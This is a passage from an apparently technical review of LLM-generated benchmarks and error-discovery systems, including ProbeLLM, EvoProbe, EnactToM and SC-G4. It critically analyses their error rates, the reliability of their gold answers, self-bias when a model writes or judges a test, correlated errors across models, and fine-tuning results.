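The rates describe questions that ProbeLLM wrote for each model, so they are not the models' error rates on the benchmarks. They also vary between runs. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini again when comparing successive OpenAI models, and its error rate fell from 76% to 65% for MBPP and rose from 65% to 71% for MMLU. Differences of this size between two models in the table therefore mean little.

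The measured error rate depends heavily on which model generates the questions. Across four target models and four of the benchmarks, the average error rate was about 40% when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and about 55% when Llama-3.3-70B did. One target, GPT-5.2, was marked wrong on 32% of Claude's questions and 46% of Llama's. Huang and colleagues interpret the higher rates as evidence of richer and more severe weaknesses. But Llama-3.3-70B is the weaker generator, so a simpler explanation is that more of its gold answers were wrong. Separate figures on question quality for each generator would settle this, but they did not report them.

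### The comparison with AutoDetect

With GPT-5.2 writing the questions in both systems, Llama-3.1-8B failed far more often under ProbeLLM:

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 46% | 90% |
| MMLU | 67% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 45% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 78% |

Some of the gap probably comes from how Huang and colleagues rebuilt AutoDetect. Their version began with five questions from each benchmark, whether or not Llama failed them, whereas ProbeLLM began with known failures. Their AutoDetect ran for at most three rounds, and they describe no examiner that lists points to test, which was the first step in the original. It also counted a failure differently, as a score of one or two out of five. The comparison therefore shows only that ProbeLLM finds failures at a higher rate than a shortened AutoDetect.

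Huang and colleagues also report noise rates, meaning the share of failures that the clustering program left outside every group, not the share of faulty questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the noise rate was 60.9% with AutoDetect and 37.0% with ProbeLLM. Across models, ProbeLLM's noise rate ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The local search writes several versions of the same question, and these naturally end up close together, so a lower noise rate is not clear evidence of better patterns. A larger number of patterns is not clear evidence either, for the same reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, failures on the existing benchmarks formed four groups of about 60, while the failures ProbeLLM found formed 19 groups of about 13. ProbeLLM may have found finer distinctions, or it may have produced a small group around each question it varied.

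### People's checks on ProbeLLM

Five annotators, four of them doctoral students, checked samples of ProbeLLM's output. They saw each question with its gold answer and the evidence for it.

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| The question is answerable | 93.6% |
| The question is unambiguous | 96.4% |
| The gold answer is correct | 93.6% |
| The judge's verdict matches their own | 100% |
| They can pick out a failure from another group among five | 93.3% |
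| The pattern's description is faithful, specific and useful | 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 |

The gold answers are clearly better than AutoDetect's, of which people accepted 87.3%. The misplaced-failure test is also good evidence that the groups are coherent, since guessing would succeed 20% of the time. But Huang and colleagues don't state how many items the annotators checked, and the judge's perfect score applies only to deciding whether an answer matches the gold answer, not whether the gold answer is right.

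The annotators did not confirm the other 6.4% of gold answers. If models fail every question with an unconfirmed answer, these questions would account for about 8% of failures for Llama-3.1-8B, which fails 80% of questions on average, and about 17% for gpt-oss-20b, which fails 37%. The true shares could be higher if the search selects branches with faulty answers more often than others.

A ProbeLLM question costs between 5 and 10 cents on average, including the tools and the judge, so the 500 questions for one model cost less than $50.

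### EvoProbe

*EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for renewing cybersecurity benchmarks in which people have a larger role. A faulty task is a bigger problem here than a faulty question, because each task needs its own software environment and a model may spend 20 minutes on it. Each task is a self-contained exercise in which a model tries to find hidden text called a flag. The task has four to six graded steps worth ten points in total, so a model can earn part of the score without finishing.

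In the first round, eight current models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, studied examples from Cybench, an existing benchmark, and then wrote tasks. The same eight models attempted every accepted task three times. They then read the records of these attempts, chose the main cause of each failure from a fixed list and cited evidence for it. The cause chosen most often became the failure's label.

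Of 183 failed attempts that the judges labelled in this way, 27.3% came mainly from a wrong hypothesis and 23.5% from too little exploration. GPT-5.6 Terra then condensed the records into patterns of failure and success for each type of task, and EvoProbe added the stages at which models most often got stuck. In the second round, the generators received this feedback with their instructions. One model had failed because it overlooked that a program reset its state between runs. A second-round task of the same type used a service that resets with every request, so a model has to fit all the necessary steps into a single request.

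Over the two rounds, the models wrote 169 candidate tasks, of which 66 survived. Automatic checks confirmed that each task ran and its grading worked. A filter removed any task on which an earlier DeepSeek model got full marks. Agents then examined trial runs to determine whether failures came from the model or a defective task, and human reviewers made the final decision on each task.

Only the three models whose first-round tasks had been hardest wrote tasks for the second round. Guo and colleagues compare their 18 new tasks with their 18 earlier ones:

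| Average over eight models | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 4.07 | 3.59 |
| Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Tasks solved in all three attempts | 10.4% | 6.25% |

The large relative drop in the last row reflects a fall from only 15 successes to 9 among 144 model-task pairs. The average score fell for all eight models, but GPT-5.5's fell only from 5.02 to 4.98, and GPT-5.5 solved more of the new tasks than of the old ones by both stricter measures.

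Agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than it appears, because all eight were tested on the same 18 tasks. If a few of the new tasks happened to be hard, every model's score would fall. Even if the standard deviation of the tasks' average scores were only two points, a difference of 0.48 between two sets of 18 could easily arise by chance.

Guo and colleagues did not generate a second round without the feedback, so they cannot show that the feedback caused the drop. The choice of generators does not explain the drop and makes it a little more impressive, because models selected for an unusually hard first set would tend to write a slightly easier second one. The final selection is a more serious concern, because when one generator produced several valid candidates, reviewers chose among them partly based on trial runs, which may have affected the difficulty of either round.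 A useful control would simply ask the same three generators for harder tasks and have reviewers choose without knowing which tasks came from the feedback.

### EnactToM

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a comparison in *EnactToM*, because they varied how many failures the generator saw. Their benchmark tests whether models that work together can keep track of what their partners know. The agents work in a simulated house, where each can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send few messages.

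In one failed attempt, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged in but spent the first 15 turns on other jobs and told no one where the frame should go. By then a partner had guessed, and a third agent had put the frame in the wrong cabinet. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and traced 37 to breakdowns of this general kind.

Before writing a new task, the generator model reads some existing ones. A fixed share of these are tasks that a group of current models failed, and the rest are tasks they passed. The generator gets no written description of the failures, so it has to infer from the examples what makes a task hard. Juneja and colleagues set the share of failed tasks at 80% for their standard set and 90% for their hard set, with 150 tasks in each set. The results below come from matched subsets, and the percentages in those results imply that each subset had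 40 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved, standard | Tasks solved, hard | Belief questions, standard | Belief questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 4.2% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 6.7% | 27.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 34.2% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 44.2% |
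| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 36.7% |

The hard set was much harder than the standard set for the two Gemini models, even though the generator was not guided by their failures. This suggests that the difficulty is not specific to the models that guided it. No model solved any hard task in all three attempts. Five of the seven solved fewer tasks than on the standard set, while Kimi K2.5 stayed level and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved. Scores for those two and GPT-5.4 mini are less reliable because some of their runs were incomplete, and Juneja and colleagues counted the missing attempts as failures.

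The change from 80% to 90% probably did not cause the whole drop. After each attempt, the agents also answered direct questions about what their partners knew, and all seven models did better on these in the hard set, with the average rising from 19% to 45%. If the two sets differed only in how hard it is to track other agents' knowledge, these scores should have fallen too. The sets must differ in some other way, perhaps in which facts the questions cover. The generator's examples also come from a pool that gets harder as new tasks enter it, so a set written later would tend to be harder even with the same share of failures.

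In a separate experiment, Juneja and colleagues removed the examples. The share of tasks that passed the checks fell to about half, and the accepted tasks required fewer levels of reasoning about what agents know about each other's knowledge. So the examples help the generator, but the researchers did not test examples without failures, which would isolate the value of the failures.

The checks on each task are unusually thorough. A planning program confirms that some sequence of actions reaches the goal, and two language models score the task on eight criteria. Agents then attempt it with all private information shared. If they fail, the task is rejected, because the difficulty must lie in moving around the house or handling objects. Without this trial run, 51% of the tasks were unsolvable even with full information. Discarding most candidates raises the cost from about 74 cents for a task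 that passes generation to about $9.70 for one in the final benchmark.

### Which steps still need people

| System | What people still do | Errors that people found in a sample |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | Describe the task | 12.7% of reference answers and 11.3% of verdicts |
| Stochastic error ascent | Choose the reference text | None in 1,000 answers |
| ProbeLLM | Choose the starting benchmark | 6.4% of gold answers not confirmed |
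| EvoProbe | Review each task and decide whether to keep it | No rate reported for the accepted tasks |
| EnactToM | Choose the type of task and the level of reasoning | One task in 50 at the wrong level |

None of the five systems needs people to find failures or write questions. In all of them except EnactToM, whose generator is given only example tasks, models also describe the patterns behind the failures. The systems differ most in how they establish the right answer. AutoDetect relies on GPT-4's knowledge and has the highest measured error rate. The others use something outside the model, such as a paragraph, a program or a simulated house, which limits what they can test. Stochastic error ascent can find errors in recalling facts but not errors in reasoning, and EnactToM works only because a program can check where every object is.

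The error rates in the table are not directly comparable, because each covers a different kind of mistake. The students who checked stochastic error ascent looked only at whether an answer matched its paragraph, and the check on EnactToM covered only whether a task needed the stated level of reasoning. ProbeLLM's annotators asked the broadest questions, which may be one reason they found more problems.

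A compromise for ProbeLLM would be to have people review only the apparent failures. In a run of 500 questions, gpt-oss-20b failed about 185. Reviewing those would cost about $260 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid for SC-G4, about $1.40 per item. That is at least five times the cost of generating and grading all 500.

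## Comparing models on a test that one of them wrote

AutoDetect, stochastic error ascent and ProbeLLM write new questions for each target model, so their error rates are a poor basis for ranking models. SC-G4 gives every model the same 1,835 questions, but GPT-4 wrote them, drafted the answers that people then corrected, and graded the other models.

### The scores on SC-G4

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models in 2024. These are the results for nine of them, in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

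| Model | All items | Non-existent things | Popular information | Counting | Logic | Syntax | Unusual patterns | Time periods | Text manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.63 | 65.9 | 69.7 | 22.8 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 46.5 | 43.3 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.66 | 30.7 | 41.6 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.94 | 49.7 | 42.5 | 14.2 | 39.7 | 43.8 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 2.6 |
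| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24.47 | 41.3 | 34.4 | 20.7 | 35.4 | 29.7 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 23.32 | 43.6 | 31.2 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 32.8 | 20.9 | 15.2 | 0.4 |
| Phi-3 | 17.33 | 12.3 | 21.7 | 15.1 | 37.6 | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.93 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 26.6 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 12.59 | 17.9 | 17.7 | 7.8 | 17.0 | 26.2 | 10.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 7.74 | 8.9 | 15.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 19.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |

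GPT-4 scored 44.96% under human grading. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are more useful for judging the method than for choosing a model.

Eleven of the 13 models scored below 3% on text manipulation, and four of those scored zero. GPT-4 had the best score on every pattern except counting, where GPT-4o beat it by eight points.

### How far the weaknesses are shared

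Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's error patterns "can be universal", because developers build language models in similar ways and train them on similar text. The scores on individual patterns fit this conclusion. The patterns rank in almost the same order of difficulty for Claude 3 Sonnet as for GPT-4 under human grading, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped.

Low scores alone are weak evidence, though, because a weak model does badly on most hard tests, whichever model's failures inspired them. Stronger evidence would be that other models tend to fail the same individual questions as GPT-4, and the published figures allow one such comparison. Llama 2-Chat correctly answered about 2% of the items that GPT-4 failed and about 15% of those that GPT-4 got right. The gap also appears within individual patterns, so it is not just because many of GPT-4's failures involve letters. The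 figures are 3% and 23% for the pattern on popular information, and 6% and 31% for syntax.

The two models' failures overlap, but some of the overlap may come from the benchmark. If a gold answer is wrong or a question has no clear answer, both models can be marked wrong without sharing a weakness. When GPT-4 was right, the gold answer could be its own response, which other models may match more often on simple questions than on obscure ones.

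Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these problems, because researchers can check whether two models choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

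Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. For each pair of models, they estimated how tempting the wrong answers were from the mistakes of the other 36 models in the study, which included GPT-5.6. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs scored about 0.14, whether or not their answers to open-ended prompts were similar in meaning. But the calculation of chance uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder for every model. Part of the 0.14 could come from those harder questions.

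Several models can also make the same error on a question that another model gets right. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote among the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, so agreement between models is a risky way for benchmark builders to check their gold answers.

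It is reasonable to expect that an error pattern found in one model will often cause errors in others. "Universal" is too strong for SC-G4, which tested patterns from only one model. A fuller test would also build a benchmark from Claude's failures and give it to GPT-4. If GPT-4 did about as badly on Claude's patterns as on its own, the choice of target model would matter little.

### Why GPT-4 came first

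GPT-4 beat the next model, GPT-4o, by 16 points on SC-G4, even though Chen and colleagues' patterns describe what GPT-4 gets wrong. The three main possible explanations are that the gold answers favour GPT-4, that the judge favours GPT-4, or that GPT-4 was really better at these questions.

The judge can account for only a small part of GPT-4's lead over GPT-4o. When judging, GPT-4 scored itself 2.7 points higher than people did, but it leads by 13.3 points even with the human figure. To produce that remaining gap, the judge would have had to reject about 30% of GPT-4o's correct answers, and it rejected only about 4% of GPT-4's. Its error rate could be higher for other models' answers, but probably not seven times as high unless the gold answers contributed to the errors.

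The gap is also unlikely to come only from mistakes that annotators overlooked when they edited GPT-4's responses into gold answers. Even if GPT-4o had answered every affected item correctly, turning a tie into a 16-point lead would take about 147 such items, or 8% of the benchmark.

Ambiguous questions could add to the effect. When several answers are acceptable, GPT-4's answer is likely to become the gold answer, and a judge may then mark the others wrong. This could easily happen with the item about the cemetery's iron gates.

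If the gold answers favour GPT-4 in this way, its lead should shrink on tasks where the answer leaves little room for interpretation. Counting and text manipulation are the clearest examples, and separating them from the rest gives these scores:

| Model | Counting and text manipulation (503 items) | Other six patterns (1,332 items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 36.5% |
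| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9.1% | 28.7% |

GPT-4's lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from the other six patterns. This would happen if the gold answers favoured GPT-4, but it could also mean that GPT-4o was better with letters and worse at recalling facts or rejecting false premises. GPT-4 did beat Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B on the letter tasks, so at least some of its lead over them is probably real.

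Questions about non-existent things also suggest a real difference between the two OpenAI models. A correct response only has to recognise that the thing doesn't exist, so it depends little on GPT-4's wording. GPT-4o scored 31% on these questions, below GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet. A bias towards GPT-4 would not easily explain why GPT-4o scored below the other three. Chen and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4o on images and sound as well as text did not help it to spot false premises, but they did not test this. These questions account for about 3.4 of the 16 points.

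### What the 115-item check can exclude

Chen and colleagues' judge performed about as well on the 115 items with independently written gold answers as on the full benchmark. This makes it unlikely that the judge could recognise correct answers only when they resembled GPT-4's own text.

The published precision and recall imply that 63 of the 115 responses were correct. If the responses were GPT-4's, as in the main check, it scored about 55% against independent gold answers, compared with 45% on the whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 115 items, which may have been easier than average. Still, the result doesn't suggest that GPT-4's score depends on gold answers based on its own responses.

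Chen and colleagues published no results for other models on the 115 items, so the check does not show whether those gold answers lower other models' scores. GPT-4o could give a correct answer that agrees with the independent gold answer but not with the edited one. People could grade the responses of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet against the independent answers for about $320 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid. Comparing those grades with the judge's verdicts on the same items would show how much of GPT-4's lead came from the scoring.

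### Measuring self-bias

Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a benchmark that it generated. A high score on its own test is not enough to show this, because the test might be easy or the model might be good. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare the model with a group of reference models, on its own benchmark and on one that people made:

relative score = model's score ÷ average score of the reference models

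self-bias = relative score on its own benchmark − relative score on the human benchmark

Suppose a model scores 60% on its own test and the reference models average 50%, so its relative score is 1.20. On a human-made test of the same subject, it scores 77% and the others average 70%, so its relative score is 1.10. The self-bias is the difference, 0.10. This is a tenth of the reference average, which on the model's own test is five percentage points.

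Yuan and colleagues measured the self-bias of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote questions and gold answers in mathematics and language understanding, and the human benchmarks were MATH and MMLU-Pro. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

They then looked for the causes by changing one part of the benchmark at a time:

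| Source of bias | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold answers | The model answers human-written questions, and its answers become the gold answers | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of questions | The model writes the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini rewords and answers them | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style of writing | The model rewords human questions but leaves their gold answers alone | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

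Each percentage is a share of the sum of the three effects. In both subjects that sum is larger than the measured self-bias, so the effects overlap and the shares are only approximate. The ranking of the effects is still clear. Wrong gold answers have the largest effect because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In the extreme case, a model that is right 80% of the time and always repeats its errors would score 100% against its own answers, while a perfect model would score 80%.

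The human benchmarks are also a biased baseline. Yuan and colleagues found signs that some of the seven models had seen MATH or MMLU-Pro questions in training. Seeing the questions raises a model's relative score on the human benchmark, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is. It also lowers the other models' relative scores on that benchmark, which makes their self-bias look larger.

Nobody can calculate GPT-4's self-bias on SC-G4 because the benchmark has no human-made counterpart, but the averages allow a rough estimate. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B average 26.5% on SC-G4. A self-bias of 0.103 times that average would be 2.7 points, which would explain only about a sixth of GPT-4's lead over GPT-4o. The true figure may well be smaller, since people corrected the gold answers, but it could also be larger because the models and tasks are so different.

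### Combining several generators

Silencer, Yuan and colleagues' proposed remedy, uses several generators instead of one. The generators share their lists of topics and reword each other's questions. Each one also receives the others' answers to its questions and can change its gold answers. Silencer then combines the resulting benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose model scores agree best with the combined results.

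In mathematics, self-bias fell from 0.121 to 0.014. (The starting figure differs from 0.103 because this experiment used random subsets of the generators and a larger pool of reference models.) The changes to individual questions and answers lowered it only to 0.100. Mixing the benchmarks lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting accounted for the remaining drop. Mixing helps largely because a model that wrote a seventh of the questions can gain an unfair advantage on only that seventh. The remaining bias was 0.030 with three generators and 0.005 with seven.

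Model scores on the combined benchmarks also agreed better with scores on human-made ones. The average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833 across three subjects and two methods of writing questions. The gold answers improved much less. In mathematics, o3-mini graded 87.7% of them as correct before the changes and 89.2% afterwards. Most of the wrong answers remained, but they no longer favoured one model so strongly. Combining generators will not remove a mistake they all share, and a model outside the group will still be marked wrong for answering correctly.

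In SC-G4, several models could write questions from GPT-4's patterns, and annotators could see all the models' answers before writing the gold answer. GPT-4 would then have little advantage from having helped write the test, but the test would still target its weaknesses.

### When the same model writes and judges

Yuan and colleagues studied questions with definite answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation, where a model may judge quality as well as write the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each test ranked the translations. Every model ranked itself first on average across four languages.

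To separate writing from judging, Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program for assessing translations. They define self-bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. A negative number means that the model does better on its own:

| Model | It only writes the test | It writes and judges |
|---|---|---|
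| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.550 |

The size of the two effects varies a lot between models. Judging made little difference for GPT-4.1 but accounted for most of the bias for Claude Opus 4. The bias is measured against rankings by the other two models, which have their own biases.

Xu and colleagues trace part of the problem to repetitive writing. In languages the models handled less well, each repeated its own stock phrases, which it could then translate better than the other models could. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias. Translating from English into Bemba or Aymara produced much less bias than translating in the other direction, because all three models write varied English. Xu and colleagues report a similar contrast when the models answered chat prompts, with self-bias near zero in English and Korean.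 But GPT-4.1 does not fit that description, since its self-bias was −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba.

SC-G4 is in English, so GPT-4's writing style was probably a minor advantage. The study also found that Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all put three weaker open models in the same order, which suggests that self-bias has little effect on comparisons between models of very different ability. Self-bias is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's 40-point lead over Llama 2-Chat, but it could matter in a comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

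Kim and colleagues also used one model, the judge, to supply the answer key for others. Models less accurate than the judge looked better than they were, especially those from the judge's company, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. More accurate models looked worse than they were, because they lost points whenever they were right and the judge was wrong. The judge in SC-G4 had a human-corrected gold answer, which should prevent most of this, except where annotators missed a mistake.

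### Tests that penalise the model behind them

Using a model to choose the questions can have the opposite effect. Phang and colleagues filtered four test sets with the algorithm AFLite, whose classifiers work from the internal representations of the questions in another model, called the adversary. They used 18 different adversaries, all from the time of BERT, and after each filtering they tested every model on the remaining items.

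Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version of MNLI, which sets the same kind of task as Adversarial NLI. On the version filtered with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

The rankings changed partly because the MNLI scores now lay within about ten points of each other, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. But the adversary was also at a disadvantage. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with one model and then ranked a separately trained copy of that model, the copy usually ranked several places lower than on the full test, and never higher.

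Five people had labelled each item in two of the test sets, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the items that remained. Those items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In each case, the comparison between models depends heavily on the least certain gold answers.

Tests that people write to fool a particular model show signs of the same penalty. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored at about chance, but RoBERTa, which the test writers had tried to fool, scored well below chance. The researchers caution that there were too few datasets of this kind to draw firm conclusions.

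### Which effect should be larger

Self-bias should outweigh the penalty when a model supplies the gold answers or judges the responses, and nobody removes the questions it gets right. The opposite should hold when people or reliable programs determine the answers and the test keeps only questions that the model failed. The penalty was most extreme in the first round of Adversarial NLI, where the target model scored zero by design.

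CHASE combines both influences, because GPT-4o-mini helped write the arithmetic problems but Patel and colleagues then filtered out most of those it could solve. Since other models checked the gold answers, the penalty from filtering is probably larger than any advantage GPT-4o-mini gained from helping to write the problems.

In SC-G4, both effects should be fairly weak. Chen and colleagues selected patterns that GPT-4 had failed on, but they did not filter out finished questions that GPT-4 answered correctly. If other models share GPT-4's weaknesses, selecting these patterns lowers their scores too and changes the ranking little. People also corrected the gold answers, which should have removed most of the largest source of self-bias. GPT-4's lead is less paradoxical than it first appears, because a good model can come first on a test of its own weaknesses if those weaknesses are worse in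 its rivals.

The simplest precaution is to leave the model that built a test out of the ranking. Phang and colleagues similarly advise against using the adversary's own score to measure how hard a test is. On SC-G4, that leaves 12 models to compare. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo might still benefit from similarities to GPT-4, so comparing Claude 3 Sonnet with Llama-3-70B is safer. Those two differ by only 1.15 points, which could be due to chance on a test of this size.

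### What a score of 45% means

GPT-4 succeeded on 44.96% of the questions, but Chen and colleagues designed them to be difficult for it, so the score does not mean that GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 55% of the questions people asked it in 2024.

The overall score also depends on the mixture of patterns, which was not based on how people use language models. By human grading, GPT-4 would have scored 68% on a test containing only the logic items and 9% on one containing only text manipulation.

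To estimate everyday error, one would need to know how common such questions are and how often GPT-4 fails the rest:

everyday error = w × error on questions like these + (1 − w) × error on all other questions

If 2% of everyday questions resemble those in SC-G4 and GPT-4 fails 55% of them, these questions add 1.1 percentage points to its everyday error rate. If the share is 20%, they add 11 points. SC-G4 doesn't measure this share or how often GPT-4 fails other questions. The 55% is also probably too high for everyday versions of these tasks, which are often easier.

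### Whether the patterns measure what they name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people care whether a system can do mathematics, not how well it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. A benchmark score can be poor evidence of that ability even if every gold answer is right.

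For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence that their test measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review recommends defining the ability precisely, choosing items that represent the whole range of tasks, and controlling for other skills that the items require.

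The text manipulation pattern in SC-G4 shows why the range of tasks matters. Its name covers anything from replacing one letter to applying several rules in sequence, but GPT-4 was instructed to avoid single simple steps. GPT-4's 9% is therefore good evidence that it struggled with several text operations at once, but not much evidence about whether it could alphabetize a list of words. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

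A model can also fail a question because it lacks other skills or knowledge. The question about Ray Cooper's 1989 tour belongs to a pattern on temporal confusion, but a model might fail it because it never learned which bands Cooper toured with. Asking for those bands without mentioning a date would help to distinguish the two causes. If the model still can't name the right band, its problem is missing knowledge. Bean and colleagues recommend testing background knowledge separately for this reason.

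Statistical analysis can sometimes show whether two tests measure the same ability, but SC-G4 has too few models for this. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so their scores on two unrelated tasks will often rise together. Kearns found that a standard method for extracting abilities from benchmark scores mostly recovered a measure of model size. A new method, which treats size as a cause of ability instead of an ability, fitted the data better and predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately, but it required results from a large collection of models. SC-G4 has only 13 models, and they vary widely in size, so a correlation between its logic and syntax scores could mean that the patterns test a common skill, or only that the larger models did better on both.

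## Whether fine-tuning removes the weaknesses

A developer who knows which questions a model fails can train it on examples of them. If a little training removes the weakness, the model probably lacked only the right examples, but if the weakness survives extensive training, the cause may be more basic, such as how the model receives text. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on SC-G4 and concluded that this does not reliably fix the errors, some of which they describe as inherent "bugs". However, their figures show only that one small model learned one kind of reply and barely changed otherwise.

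### What Llama 2-Chat learned from SC-G4

The model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. Chen and colleagues trained it with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The model went through the training items five times, and longer training brought no large improvement. They divided SC-G4 in three ways:

- In the random split, 500 items served for training and 1,000 for testing. Accuracy rose from 7.40% to 10.40%.
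- In the topic split, the model trained on 629 items about ten of the Wikipedia titles and took a test of 959 items about 15 others. Accuracy rose from 8.03% to 10.01%.
- In the difficulty split, it trained on 500 items that GPT-4 had answered correctly and took a test of all 1,010 that GPT-4 had failed. Accuracy rose from 1.81% to 4.95%.

The published percentages for each pattern can be converted into numbers of correct answers, give or take one:

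| Pattern | Random split | Topic split | Difficulty split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent things | 8 → 33 of 106 | 7 → 35 of 98 | 1 → 17 of 58 |
| Popular information | 17 → 11 of 110 | 19 → 13 of 112 | 2 → 3 of 76 |
| Counting | 2 → 8 of 129 | 3 → 6 of 124 | 2 → 9 of 180 |
| Logic | 2 → 1 of 118 | 3 → 3 of 130 | 1 → 1 of 73 |
| Syntax | 28 → 34 of 145 | 28 → 25 of 125 | 6 → 7 of 109 |
| Unusual patterns | 4 → 7 of 124 | 4 → 3 of 118 | 1 → 2 of 134 |
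| Time periods | 11 → 10 of 118 | 12 → 11 of 113 | 3 → 10 of 134 |
| Text manipulation | 2 → 0 of 150 | 1 → 0 of 139 | 3 → 0 of 246 |
| All except non-existent things | 66 → 71 of 894 | 70 → 61 of 861 | 18 → 32 of 952 |

In the random split, questions about non-existent things account for 25 of the 30 extra correct answers. The other seven patterns together gained five correct answers out of 894, which could easily be chance. In the topic split, those seven patterns lost nine, so the whole improvement came from questions about non-existent things.

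The difficulty split shows better results for the other patterns, but the gains, seven answers each on counting and time periods, are too small to rely on. GPT-4, as the judge, accepted about 76 of its own wrong answers to these same items, more than the tuned model's total score of about 50. The gains would be unreliable even if GPT-4 judged Llama more strictly. This split was also a poor test of training on text manipulation, because the training set could include only the 25 such items that GPT-4 had answered correctly.

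Counting is the only other pattern that improved in all three splits. The three test sets share many items, so this is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Answers to counting questions are also often small numbers, so a model that had only learned to reply with a small number would sometimes be right.

### Learning to say that a thing does not exist

Before training, Llama 2-Chat accepted the premise of the question about the Edinburgh and Northern Railway's solar-powered train and invented an energy efficiency of around 15%. After training, it replied that there was no record of such a train. The version from the topic split gave much the same reply, although it had not been trained on questions about that railway. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model can sense its own uncertainty and that training made it more cautious about uncertain questions.

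The same scores would result if the model had learned to deny things more often, whether or not they exist. Nearly every question in this pattern has the same correct response, so a model can raise its score by giving that response without examining the question. The model also had few examples to learn from, about 44 questions of this kind if the training set had its proportional share of the items left over from the test.

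Distinguishing the two explanations requires questions about real things that sound equally unlikely. A question about the invented "Karpov Invitational", for example, could have a partner about Linares 1994, a tournament that Anatoly Karpov really won. A simple measure would then be

discernment = share of invented things denied − share of real things denied

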